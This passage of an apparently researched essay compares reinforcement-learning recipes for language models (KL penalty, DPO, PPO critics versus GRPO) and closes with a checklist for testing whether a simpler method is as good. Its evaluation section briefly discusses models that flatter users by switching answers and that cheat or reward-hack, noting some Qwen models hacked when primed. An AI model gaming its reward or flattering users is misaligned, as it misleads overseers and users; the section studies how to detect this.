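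The two simple recipes, JustRL and Lite PPO, keep different techniques. In the *Tricks or Traps?* experiments, JustRL's looser upper limit helped models that had already had some post-training, but did little for base models and sometimes harmed them. Post-trained models also generally did better with GRPO's weighting than with Lite PPO's. Copying either recipe to a different starting model may therefore give poor results. None of the runs in Lite PPO's tests used a critic or KL penalty, so they show only that critic-free training needs fewer extras than DAPO has.

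Researchers have since used similar recipes on larger models. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter model to check mathematical proofs, using GRPO with no KL penalty and responses of up to 64,000 tokens. A larger language model supplied the reward.

### The KL penalty as the mixed case

Three projects dropped the KL penalty from reasoning training in early 2025. ByteDance's *DAPO* (2025) argues that long reasoning takes the policy far from its starting point anyway, so the penalty is unnecessary. The team never tested the removal separately, and it attributes its improvement from 30% to 50% on AIME 2024 to five other changes.

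Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give a more convincing reason for dropping the penalty. It keeps the policy close to responses that a learned reward model can score reliably, which is unnecessary when a program checks the answers. Their method, Dr. GRPO, leaves the penalty out from the start.

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters with a critic but no penalty, and training stayed stable. The largest model beat one that DeepSeek had trained from the same base with its R1-Zero method, and it took a tenth as many steps. A lab can evidently drop either the critic or the penalty and keep the other.

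Without the penalty, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the objective contains nothing about the starting model, so training may destroy skills that the reward doesn't measure.

Suppose the starting model gives one correct answer a 30% chance, another correct answer 10%, and a wrong answer 60%. With a reward of 1 for either correct answer and a KL penalty weighted by β = 0.1, the best policy gives the correct answers 75% and 25%, which keeps their original proportions. Without the penalty, every split between them earns the same reward, including one that never uses the second answer. Similarly, if the reward ignores the model's French or its politeness, either can get worse without lowering the reward. A team that only wants a high mathematics score can accept such losses more easily than a company that sells a general assistant.

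The penalty's value is less obvious with learned reward models than its history suggests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that it worked much like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same true reward. The researchers therefore set it to zero in their other experiments, though they warned that the result might depend on their settings.

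*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy worked better than keeping the original reference and using either a weaker penalty or one that gradually weakened. The researchers think these updates keep the policy close to responses that the reward model can still score accurately.

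Labs may have better tools for protecting old skills. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that a larger penalty only partly prevented forgetting, and that averaging the weights of different versions of the model balanced new behaviour and old skills much better.

Long training runs are another reason to keep the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that it preserved the variety of the policy's answers better than DAPO's techniques and temperature changes did. But as the policy improves, its accumulated divergence from a fixed reference can dominate the objective after a few hundred steps and stall training, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). ProRL, a recipe for long runs, therefore keeps the penalty but resets the reference to a recent copy of the policy. After several resets, the penalty no longer ties the policy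 to its starting point, so it does less to protect old skills.

JustRL started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as ProRL and finished slightly ahead after more than 4,000 steps, without the penalty that ProRL used. A small model can therefore train for a long time without a penalty. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty was useless, because the recipes differ in many other ways.

Sometimes the penalty instead limits how far the policy moves while it learns from one batch of rollouts. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalized divergence from the version of the policy that had produced the batch. Without that penalty, GRPO collapsed when the only reward came at the end. These controlled tests trained models from scratch and reused each batch for several updates. Hu and colleagues updated their policy only once per batch, which may be why they didn't have this problem.

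Some teams may also have removed a faulty version of the penalty. GRPO normally adds an estimate of the divergence directly to the loss. The estimate is right on average, but its gradient, which determines the update, is wrong on average. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared this version with ones whose gradient is correct on average, training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 150 steps. The correct versions always did better. A team that got better results by removing GRPO's usual penalty might therefore see no improvement over a correct penalty.

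Removing the penalty has lasted best in training on mathematics with checked answers, and the sceptic can reasonably count that as a lasting simplification. The sceptic can't say the same of training against a learned judge, because NVIDIA restored the penalty for it in Nemotron 3 Super. Whether the removal will last in agent training is still unsettled.

### DPO disappeared, but the old pipeline did not return

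DPO is harder to reconcile with this view, because it removed more components at once than any other method and most leading recipes no longer use it. Two of those components, sampling during training and a separate judge of responses, are common again.

Most labs still train without a critic, and AI feedback has replaced much of the human ranking, so labs have not gone back to InstructGPT's pipeline. By the earlier memory count, training a 7-billion-parameter policy with a judge of the same size and no reference model takes no more memory than training it using DPO with a reference model. However, the newer recipes also have to sample responses, and some use much larger judges.

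The sceptic also gets some support from Lambert's hypothesis that labs needed DPO less once they made supervised data with their own models. If he is right, labs dropped the DPO stage because they no longer needed it. But Lambert is also struck by how much preference training can do, including for mathematics and code, so labs may have lost something useful if his hypothesis is wrong.

The supervised stage has also changed. Timbers says it used to be generally useful, whereas in R1 it mainly prepared the model for reinforcement learning. A stage can therefore return with a narrower purpose.

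### Qwen models, mathematics and a short record

Most of the experiments that favour simpler training methods use mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The reward on these problems is unusually accurate, and the model doesn't have to deal with a changing environment. Success on them is weak evidence that the same methods would work for giving tactful advice or doing a week of software work.

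Many of the experiments also start from Alibaba's Qwen models, which may be unusually easy to train this way. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave several pretrained models 500 mathematics questions without the usual formatting that marks a question and its answer. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every question, while DeepSeek-V3's base model was the least likely to answer. On five benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model averaged 38.2% with the bare question and 23.8% with four worked examples in the prompt.

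The team suspects that Alibaba pretrained its Qwen models on text that joined questions with their answers. If so, the models had already received something like a supervised stage, and a recipe that skips that stage could work well on Qwen but fail on other models.

The record is also short. DeepSeek's recipes without a critic span sixteen months, from December 2024 to April 2026. InstructGPT and Llama 2, the two early recipes with a critic, were also sixteen months apart, and an observer in July 2023 could have concluded just as confidently that the critic would last.

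## Does a critic still help when batch size and compute are matched?

DeepSeek and NVIDIA train agents without a critic, while Z.ai has gone back to using one. One side may be wrong, or each may be right for its own conditions. Most published comparisons don't settle this because they use a single batch size (the number of rollouts behind each policy update). VAPO used 512 and SAO used 128. Several comparisons, including those by Qi and colleagues and Venkatraman and colleagues, also don't count the compute the critic uses.

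*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) is the best controlled comparison so far. The team at the data company Scale AI completed more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied the batch size, the task, and how heavily PPO relied on its critic. PPO and GRPO used the same objective to update the policy, so they differed mainly in how they calculated advantages.

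### Noise and tilt

The true policy gradient is the direction in which changing the policy's weights would raise the expected reward fastest. A lab can only estimate it from a batch of rollouts. The estimate can be noisy, meaning its direction varies from batch to batch. It can also be biased, meaning that even the average over endless batches would point in the wrong direction.

A larger batch reduces noise in the gradient estimate but not bias. A good critic also reduces noise, because its predictions account for some of the variation in rewards. But when PPO bootstraps from those predictions, their errors bias the gradient. GRPO uses only observed rewards, so its gradient is usually noisier but has little or no bias.

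Wei and colleagues describe each method with two numbers. The first, c, is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true one. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The second, v, is the noise scale: the variance of the gradient from a single rollout, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. With B rollouts in a batch, the expected alignment with the true gradient is roughly

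expected alignment ≈ c / √(1 + v/B)

When B is much smaller than v, the alignment is close to c × √(B/v), so a lab has to quadruple the batch to double it. When B is much larger than v, the alignment approaches c and extra rollouts barely increase it.

The formula leaves out the gradient's length because common optimisers such as AdamW are largely unaffected by it. This avoids penalising GRPO for including each rollout's own reward in the group average, which in groups of eight shortens the average gradient by an eighth but doesn't change its direction.

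If PPO has less noise but more tilt, it can lead at small batch sizes and fall behind at large ones. The formula puts the crossover at

B\* = (c_PPO² × v_GRPO − c_GRPO² × v_PPO) / (c_GRPO² − c_PPO²)

As an invented example, suppose PPO has c = 0.80 and v = 200, while GRPO has c = 0.95 and v = 1,000. The numerator is 640 − 180.5 = 459.5 and the denominator is 0.2625, so the better method changes at a batch size of about 1,750.

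| Batch size | PPO's expected alignment | GRPO's expected alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 512 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 1,750 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 8,192 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

PPO can reduce the tilt by relying less on the critic, but this adds noise. If that changed PPO's values to c = 0.93 and v = 400, the crossover would move to about 13,400. Beyond that point, GRPO could lead by at most 0.02, which might be too small to notice in practice.

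Longer tasks can also move the crossover. Each action adds a random contribution to a rollout's gradient, and because these contributions are uncorrelated, their variances add up. The final reward still lies between 0 and 1 however long the task is. From this, the team proves that the noise scale grows at most in proportion to the number of actions, provided the true gradient doesn't shrink. The noise scale may grow more slowly than that, but if both noise scales in the first example doubled, the crossover would also double, to about 3,500.

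### What happened as batches grew

The team tested the idea on simulated control, mathematics and terminal tasks. The control tasks were Pendulum, where the policy swings up a pole, and HalfCheetah, where it makes a jointed runner move forward. These tasks used small networks and episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions, with the reward only at the end. In the mathematics runs, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote answers of up to 4,096 tokens. In the terminal runs, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model typed commands on a computer for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, and hidden tests scored the result.

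PPO used VAPO's length rule with three settings of α, which controls how much training relies on the critic. At the first token, the final reward kept about 51% of its weight with light reliance (α = 1.5), 14% with moderate reliance (α = 0.5), and less than 0.01% with heavy reliance (α = 0.1). The team counted a method as leading only if its margin was more than twice the standard error.

| Task | GRPO against PPO, heavy reliance | Moderate reliance | Light reliance |
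|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads from 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie at 16,384 | PPO leads throughout the largest sizes |
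| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Tie at 65,536 | PPO still leads at 65,536 | PPO still leads at 65,536 |
| Mathematics | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Tie at 4,096 | Tie at 4,096 |
| Terminal agents | Not run | Tie at 2,048 | Tie at 2,048 |

PPO led at the smallest batch size in every control setting except the five-action Pendulum. The effect of length is clearest in the heavy-reliance column for Pendulum, where the batch size GRPO needed to take the lead rose from 4 to 256 to 65,536 as the task got longer. On the longest HalfCheetah task, GRPO never caught up with the two versions of PPO that relied less on the critic.

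The language models followed the same pattern, with smaller gaps in mathematics than in terminal work. These are average test scores, in per cent:

| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy | PPO, moderate | PPO, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
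| Terminal agents, 128 | 29.1 | Not run | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal agents, 512 | 32.9 | Not run | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal agents, 2,048 | 38.9 | Not run | 39.1 | 38.5 |

The terminal results are the most relevant to GLM-5.2, but each one comes from a single training run. The team tested each finished model eight times, which shows how much scores vary between tests but not between training runs. PPO's lead at the smaller batch sizes is still fairly believable, because all four PPO runs beat the GRPO run with the same batch size, by 2.9 to 5.9 points. The tie at 2,048 is less certain, since one lucky or unlucky run could hide a gap of a few points.

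Only the control tasks isolate the effect of length. The terminal and mathematics runs also differ in their models, rewards and training, so the later tie for terminal agents could have causes other than length.

### Did noise and tilt cause the crossover?

The team checked its explanation in the control tasks, where rollouts take very little compute. They froze a policy, used about two million rollouts to estimate its true gradient, and compared gradients from smaller batches with it. The formula's typical error was 0.003 for HalfCheetah and 0.015 for Pendulum. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah as episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions, and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum.

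In HalfCheetah, PPO's gradient was more biased than GRPO's at every checkpoint from the 500th update onwards, and relying heavily on the critic made the bias worse as training continued. PPO's gradient was less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, PPO had no advantage in either bias or noise, so having a critic doesn't guarantee a less noisy gradient.

The team ran only a more limited check on the language models. To test its choice of group sizes, it compared both methods' gradients with an estimate of the true gradient at two points in one mathematics run, but it did not report noise and tilt separately. The theory also applies less directly to language models, because they are trained on slightly out-of-date rollouts with an optimiser that changes the gradient's direction.

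In the control tasks, removing bootstrapping (λ = 1) changed PPO's score by less than 0.004 compared with using it lightly, so most of the critic's benefit there must have come from a better baseline. This fits the earlier evidence that critics are poor at finding the step that went wrong.

Better predictions also made surprisingly little difference to the mathematics policy. The team gave its critics the reference answer and a worked solution. By the last token, a critic with these hints explained 97% of the variation in rewards, while one without them explained 53%, but the policies trained with the two critics scored within 0.3 points of each other on the test average. For the terminal tasks, the team gave the critics the hidden tests and the target state of the computer. It did not try critics without this information, so PPO's lead there may depend on it.

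### Counting the compute

The usual argument against the critic is that it roughly doubles memory use, while the rewards from a group of sampled responses supply a baseline "for free", as *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it. That argument is good if a lab would sample those responses anyway, but weaker if the lab has to enlarge the batch to make up for the missing critic, because generating rollouts took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time in the terminal runs.

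At a small budget, the critic saved far more compute than it used. PPO with moderate reliance and a batch of 128 scored 33.8% after an estimated 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO needed a batch of 512 and 342 GPU-hours to score 32.9%. But at a batch of 2,048, GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18–29% less compute.

Those figures leave out about 50 GPU-hours the team spent training the terminal critic before the policy started to change. All the PPO runs shared that critic. A lab that wanted only one run would need the full 50 GPU-hours for it, which would raise PPO's total to 141 GPU-hours, still 59% below GRPO's 342. The estimates also leave out processor time for running the simulated computers. That time grows with the number of rollouts, so including it would favor PPO at the smaller batch size.

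The policy's learning rate is a bigger uncertainty, because the team kept it the same at every batch size. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, found that this can waste much of a larger batch. When they doubled GRPO's batch without changing the learning rate, it needed 67% more responses to reach the same score. When they also multiplied the learning rate by √2, it needed no more than before.

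If a poorly suited learning rate made GRPO's run at 512 responses per update use 67% more compute, a better rate would have reduced it from 342 to about 205 GPU-hours. If that 67% increase applied at each of the two doublings from 128 to 512, a better rate would have reduced the run to about 123 GPU-hours, less than PPO's total including the critic's early training. The second case is probably too pessimistic about PPO, because Li and colleagues started from the same learning rate with 1,024 responses per update, so it may have suited 512 fairly well. The rate could instead have been too high at 128, where large steps along a noisy gradient would probably hurt GRPO more.

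Their PPO runs suggest another reason critics help less at large batch sizes. As the batch grew, the policy's gradient became steadier, but the critic's stayed almost as noisy as before.

### Using the critic only when it predicts well

A lab doesn't have to choose one method for a whole training run. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, published in April, let the critic's recent accuracy decide. For the rollouts of each prompt, they calculate

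explained variance = 1 − variance of (reward − prediction) / variance of reward

Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, and partway through them the critic predicted 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The rewards have a variance of 0.25 and the critic's errors have a variance of 0.0725, so the explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of error variance to reward variance, is 0.71. A critic that predicted 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9 would score −1.29, which is worse than the 0 it would get by giving every rollout the same prediction. EVPO uses the critic as the baseline when explained variance is above zero and the group average otherwise, while TETHER blends the two.

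Pan and colleagues tested it on two grid puzzles (Sokoban and FrozenLake), on online shopping and on mathematics. These are the best success rates on held-out tasks:

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Shopping | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

The gaps between PPO and GRPO probably make PPO look better than it is. The team chose each task's learning rate by how much PPO improved on the untrained model in a single run, then used the same rate for GRPO. On Sokoban, GRPO also got 400 updates, while the other two methods got 500. Each score comes from only 32 held-out tasks, with 16 attempts at each.

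EVPO's lead over PPO is harder to dismiss because both used the same settings. The team also tested why EVPO did better. On Sokoban, the critic predicted badly for about the first 150 updates, and replacing it with the group average for the first 50 made training faster and steadier. On FrozenLake, adding more and more random noise to a well-trained critic made the policy steadily worse until it collapsed.

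None of these experiments used bootstrapping, so they concern a critic's noise, not its bias. EVPO also saves no memory, because the critic has to keep training even when the policy update doesn't use it.

In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) relied completely on the critic, but only on problems where it had already proved accurate. Their method, AC2, starts from part of an old solution and has the policy write several continuations of up to 10,000 tokens. The critic scores each unfinished result, and the advantage is that score minus the group average. Because the critic's score replaces the final reward, the policy can stop well short of the full 50,000 tokens.

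On olympiad proofs, AC2 passed GRPO's best score of 18.5% with 2.5 times less computation for generating text, and peaked at 20.6%. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* reported poor results for PPO with heavy reliance on its critic, but that method used the critic's predictions on every problem and at every token, without AC2's accuracy check. When Wen and colleagues removed that check, or cut the continuations to 2,000 tokens, progress stalled earlier. Bootstrapping may therefore be harmful mainly when a lab can't tell which predictions to trust.

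### Older tests on simulated robots

The same disagreement had already appeared outside language models. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with several critic-free methods on five standard control tasks, with ten runs per method. PPO did much better on all of them except CartPole, a short pole-balancing task, where it often reached the maximum score and then got worse. Better tuning might have prevented this decline.

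The experiments collected rollouts from eight simulations at a time, a small batch that should favour a critic. Each group also mixed episodes with different starting positions, so a rollout could look good just because it began somewhere easy. Language models don't have this problem because every response in a group answers the same prompt.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Group Policy Gradient*, varied the number of simulations and found a more mixed result. On LunarLander, where the policy lands a spacecraft, with 16 simulations PPO scored 158 and their critic-free method scored 76. With 128, the critic-free method led by 257 to 201. Every run had 200 rounds of training, so the larger batches also used more data.

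Batch size doesn't fully explain the difference. When de Oliveira and colleagues also tried larger groups, GRPO usually got worse. This was partly because larger groups left fewer updates within a fixed budget, but most of the pattern remained after they accounted for that. They suspect that the mixed starting positions are responsible.

### Which explanations this supports

The compute results are the best evidence yet that a larger batch replaces the critic by averaging away noise that the critic would have reduced. If so, GRPO should fall behind as the batch shrinks, and it did in both language-model settings. For terminal agents, replacing the critic this way took about four times as many rollouts.

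Longer tasks made the critic more valuable in the control experiments, as the first explanation predicts. But the critic wasn't necessary for terminal agents, at least in runs of up to 64 turns. Hou and colleagues used a batch of 128 for SAO, and PPO led at that size here, so part of SAO's advantage may depend on that choice. These experiments don't test Z.ai's more practical reason for the switch, because every task could be repeated 16 times from the same starting point and no run had to be split.

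The evidence only partly supports the claim that early tests missed something. A lab that removed its critic and tested the change with large batches could correctly find no loss, then run into trouble when rollouts began to take too much compute for batches that size. The lab would need the critic only once it had to use smaller batches, which makes this case quite different from DPO's failures on programming.

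Sceptics who blame weak comparisons can point to batch size as an overlooked setting. Supporters of PPO and GRPO could both have reported honest results and still disagreed because they used different batch sizes. But the difference between the methods persisted when both used the same objective, and the noise measurements help explain its pattern, so fashion can't be the only reason labs have brought critics back.

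Large labs also have a stronger case than smaller teams for leaving the critic out permanently. If DeepSeek and NVIDIA can afford very large batches, omitting it may save them money. A team with a small budget and slow, expensive agent runs has more reason to train a critic, but may also find it hardest to provide the extra memory.

### Reward models and human labels

The crossover formula does not apply directly to the other components that labs removed, because the "true" gradient in these experiments is the gradient of whatever reward the lab supplies, and a reward model or a set of human labels determines that reward.

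Suppose, as an invented example, that the gradient of a learned reward has a cosine of 0.7 with the gradient of what people want. With enough rollouts, a method's updates can match the learned reward's gradient perfectly, but they will still have a cosine of only 0.7 with the gradient of what people want. Over-optimisation may also widen this gap during training.

More labels will average out random disagreement among human labellers (noise), but not a shared preference for longer answers (tilt). A judge model may be more consistent than people but have a stronger tilt, so a lab might do better with cheap model labels when it can afford few human ones, and with human labels when it can afford many. This is a guess, because nobody has measured such a crossover. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* used only checked answers or tests for its language-model rewards, and Pan and colleagues say that EVPO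 may behave differently with learned reward models.

### The experiment that would settle more

The useful step that needs the least compute would be to repeat the comparison between the 91 and 342 GPU-hour runs. Four more runs of each method would take about 1,730 GPU-hours, roughly 8% of the 21,000 that the team used for all its language-model experiments. If PPO's advantage held in most of them, having only one training run per method would no longer be a serious objection.

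A fuller test would tune the learning rate separately for each method and batch size, and continue every run until it reached the same score instead of stopping at 200 updates. It would include the critic's early training, the simulated computers and the memory in each method's resource use. It should also include a critic that can't see the hidden tests, and a batch size of 8,192 to check whether GRPO eventually overtakes PPO on terminal work or only ties with it.

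To resolve the question about GLM-5.2, researchers would need to compare PPO and GRPO on runs long enough to require summaries partway through, including some tasks that an agent can attempt only once. GRPO would need a workable way to compare the segments between summaries, or a substitute for the group average. If GRPO still matched PPO with the same total compute, Z.ai's return to the critic would look like one engineering choice among several. If it fell behind even with very large batches, the lack of groups to compare would matter more than the noise.

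## How to test a claim that a simpler method is as good

Few teams could repeat the 1,200 training runs behind the best comparison of PPO and GRPO. Most have to judge a claim from someone else's tables or a handful of their own runs. The eight steps below work in either case, and they test the usual claim that a recipe does just as well without some component.

A small, noisy test will often show no clear difference between two methods even if one is worse, so careless testing can easily make a simpler method seem as good as the one it replaces. This biases the results towards removing components.

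### 1. Name the removed part's job and what does it now

The first step, before any training, is to write down what the removed component did and what will do that job instead. This shows where the simpler method might fail. If a group average will replace a critic, for example, the method should be tested on long tasks and on tasks that the model can't attempt several times.

A paper that lists only what the removal saves, such as memory or settings, hasn't identified what now does the removed component's job. Sometimes nothing does, as when DeepSeek dropped the supervised stage for R1-Zero and got reasoning that was hard to read. The test then has to cover damage that the main benchmark doesn't measure.

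### 2. Tune the fuller method as hard as the simpler one

Qi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model using a critic that already included several published repairs, and the model's AIME 2025 score stopped improving after about 100 steps. After they added two repairs of their own, bounded predictions and unscaled advantages, the critic beat the group method. A team that gave up before making those two changes would have wrongly concluded that critics don't work at this scale.

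A fair comparison allows both methods the same number of tuning runs and keeps the problems used to choose settings out of the final score. In their mathematics experiments, Wei and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint on 500 held-out problems, then tested it on five other benchmarks.

The comparison should also include the best existing model. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. The best of them scored 79.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 64.3% for the model they started from. But Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 82.9%.

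Unequal tuning often shows up in a paper's appendix, where the new method's settings come from a search and the old method's are a software package's defaults. Another warning sign is that the old method collapsed during training, because a collapse usually has a fixable cause.

### 3. Match total compute

The comparison should match total compute, including sampling, updates to every model, any judge, the critic's pretraining and any simulated computers. Matching only the number of rollouts leaves out the critic's compute, and matching only the number of updates leaves out the extra rollouts that a group needs. GPU-hours also partly account for memory use if they include every processor the run reserves. A run that needs 16 processors for 20 hours because of its critic uses 320 GPU-hours, while one that fits on eight and takes 36 hours uses 288. If a table gives only the batch size or the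 number of steps, the methods probably didn't use equal compute.

One budget is not enough, because a method can lead early and finish lower. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying this. They describe the pass rate R after compute C with a curve that levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

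R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the plateau, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose two methods start at 20%, with B = 1. The fast one has a plateau of 50% and makes half of its gain in 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a plateau of 65% but needs 3,000 GPU-hours to make half of its gain. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the fast method leads by 35% to 31%. They are tied at 3,000, and by 9,000 the slow method leads by 54% to 47%.

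The team found this pattern with batch size and response length. Small batches looked better at first but levelled off lower. Training with a 32,000-token limit progressed more slowly than with a 14,000-token limit but ended higher. The plateaus of three identical runs varied by about 0.02, which the team used as its margin of error. Curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours predicted the next 8,000 well.

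*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives less reason for optimism about using these curves on a small budget. It reports that the plateau usually appears only late in training, at a scale most teams can't afford. Forecasts for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute already used, but those for coding and planning varied more. A short run can therefore give a fair idea of how a method will do in the next stretch of training, but not of its final performance.

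### 4. Change one thing at a time

Two named training recipes often differ in half a dozen ways, so a table that compares only the finished recipes can't show which difference mattered. The table should also include rows for intermediate versions that add the changes one at a time.

It also helps to test both removing the part from the fuller recipe and adding it to the simpler one. Khatri and colleagues ran similar tests on numerical precision. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit numbers raised the plateau of an early version of their recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing this change from the finished recipe made little difference to the same 8-billion-parameter model, apparently because other changes had made training more stable. But the change still helped a larger model with a different architecture. A team that ran only the removal test on the small model would have dropped a change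 that helps the larger one.

### 5. Vary task length, batch size and model family

In experiments by Wei and colleagues, the better method could change with task length or batch size, so a result from one combination may not hold for another. A test should include at least the longest tasks the lab expects to train on and the largest batch it can run.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) show most clearly, in *Spurious Rewards*, why a simpler method needs testing on several model families. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 0 or 1 at random. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and 24.1 when they rewarded a particular wrong answer. The random and wrong-answer rewards mostly failed on Llama and OLMo models. They also helped Qwen much less on AIME 2025, whose questions were released after the model's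 training data was collected, and correct rewards had a clear advantage there.

Researchers still disagree about the cause:

- In a revised version from February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to GRPO's limit on each update, which can strengthen habits the model already has. One such habit is reasoning in Python code without running it. This rose from 65% of Qwen's answers to more than 90%.
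- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames contaminated data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.
- Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found gains in a Llama model too, and calculated that the limit on updates is too weak to explain them. They argue that a stronger model has fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.
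- Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, got gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, so contamination can't be the whole explanation.

Mao and colleagues also found that the same training with correct rewards had different effects on two checkpoints of one OLMo model. Both started at 3.5% accuracy, but the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%. Two models with the same starting score are therefore not necessarily comparable. The task also matters. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of task.

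A training run with random rewards is a useful control. If it improves the score nearly as much as the methods under test, that model and benchmark are a poor way to choose between those methods. Any general claim about training methods deserves suspicion if the paper tests only Qwen models.

### 6. Use several seeds and report the uncertainty

Scores vary because a model's answers differ each time a lab tests it, and because each training run of the same method produces a different model. Repeating the test reduces only the first kind of noise.

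Hochlehnert and colleagues measured test noise by running each of nine models 20 times, and they recommend averaging at least ten runs on a benchmark as small as AIME 2024. Hardware also affected the results, with one model's score changing by up to 8 points between computer clusters.

They then retested the Open-RS models, whose makers had reported gains of 10–15% from reinforcement learning. Over ten passes on AIME 2024, the starting model averaged 28.7% and the three Open-RS models averaged between 28.9% and 31.3%. The standard deviations were 4.8 points for the starting model and 7.7 for the best Open-RS model, so the standard error of the difference is

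√(4.8² + 7.7²) / √10 ≈ 2.9 points

That is larger than the 2.6-point lead. DeepScaleR, another model trained from the same starting point, averaged 37.0%, a lead of about three standard errors.

Training noise can be much larger. In one set of 16 random-reward runs by Mao and colleagues, the best run raised a checkpoint's accuracy from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the average gain was 4.5 points. Random rewards are an extreme case, but publishing only the best run exaggerates any method's gain to some degree. Researchers who report a score to a decimal place without an error margin usually haven't measured the noise.

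### 7. Measure what the reward does not score

Training can damage anything the reward doesn't measure, and a benchmark with the same scoring rule won't detect the damage. A results table that reports only accuracy suggests that nobody checked for such damage.

Evaluators can test readability by asking people to compare answers without telling them which model wrote which. A test of refusals needs both harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar, because a model that refuses everything would do well on the harmful ones alone. To measure flattery, evaluators can ask each question with and without a user's mistaken opinion and count how often the model changes its answer to agree. To catch cheating, they can include some tasks that can't be done honestly, so that any apparent success is suspect.

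Detecting rare faults requires large samples. If 300 transcripts contain no cheating, the true rate could still be about 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or about 1,000 cases in 100,000 rollouts. Cheating also depends on the model, so finding none in a small model is weak evidence that a larger one won't cheat. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it, unlike Qwen models of similar size, and that a policy too weak to find an exploit can't use it.

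### 8. Write down in advance what would make you restore the part

People who have just simplified a training method can usually find a reason to overlook a bad result. Before the first run, the team should therefore agree on the largest drop in performance it will accept and on any events, such as a collapse, that would lead it to restore the removed component.

Suppose the team will accept a loss of 2 points, and the simpler method scores 0.5 points lower with a standard error of 1.5. The 95% confidence interval extends from 3.4 points worse to 2.4 points better, so the team hasn't shown that the method is good enough. If more runs cut the standard error to 0.7, the interval narrows to between 1.9 points worse and 0.9 points better, and the method passes. Papers that don't check the interval against an acceptable loss often call two methods "comparable" because the difference isn't statistically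 significant, without saying how large a loss the test could have missed.

The agreement should also specify when to repeat the test. For example, a lab that drops its critic might rerun the test whenever its typical rollout doubles in length.

### The procedure applied to SAO

Hou and colleagues claim the opposite, that the more complex method is better, so their comparison has to be fair to the simpler one. They compared SAO, the critic-based method used for GLM-5.2, with GRPO on four sets of mathematics problems. Every run started from a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that they had trained to use Python. The clipping rule in the table is SAO's filter for out-of-date tokens.

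| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT Nov 2025 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 |
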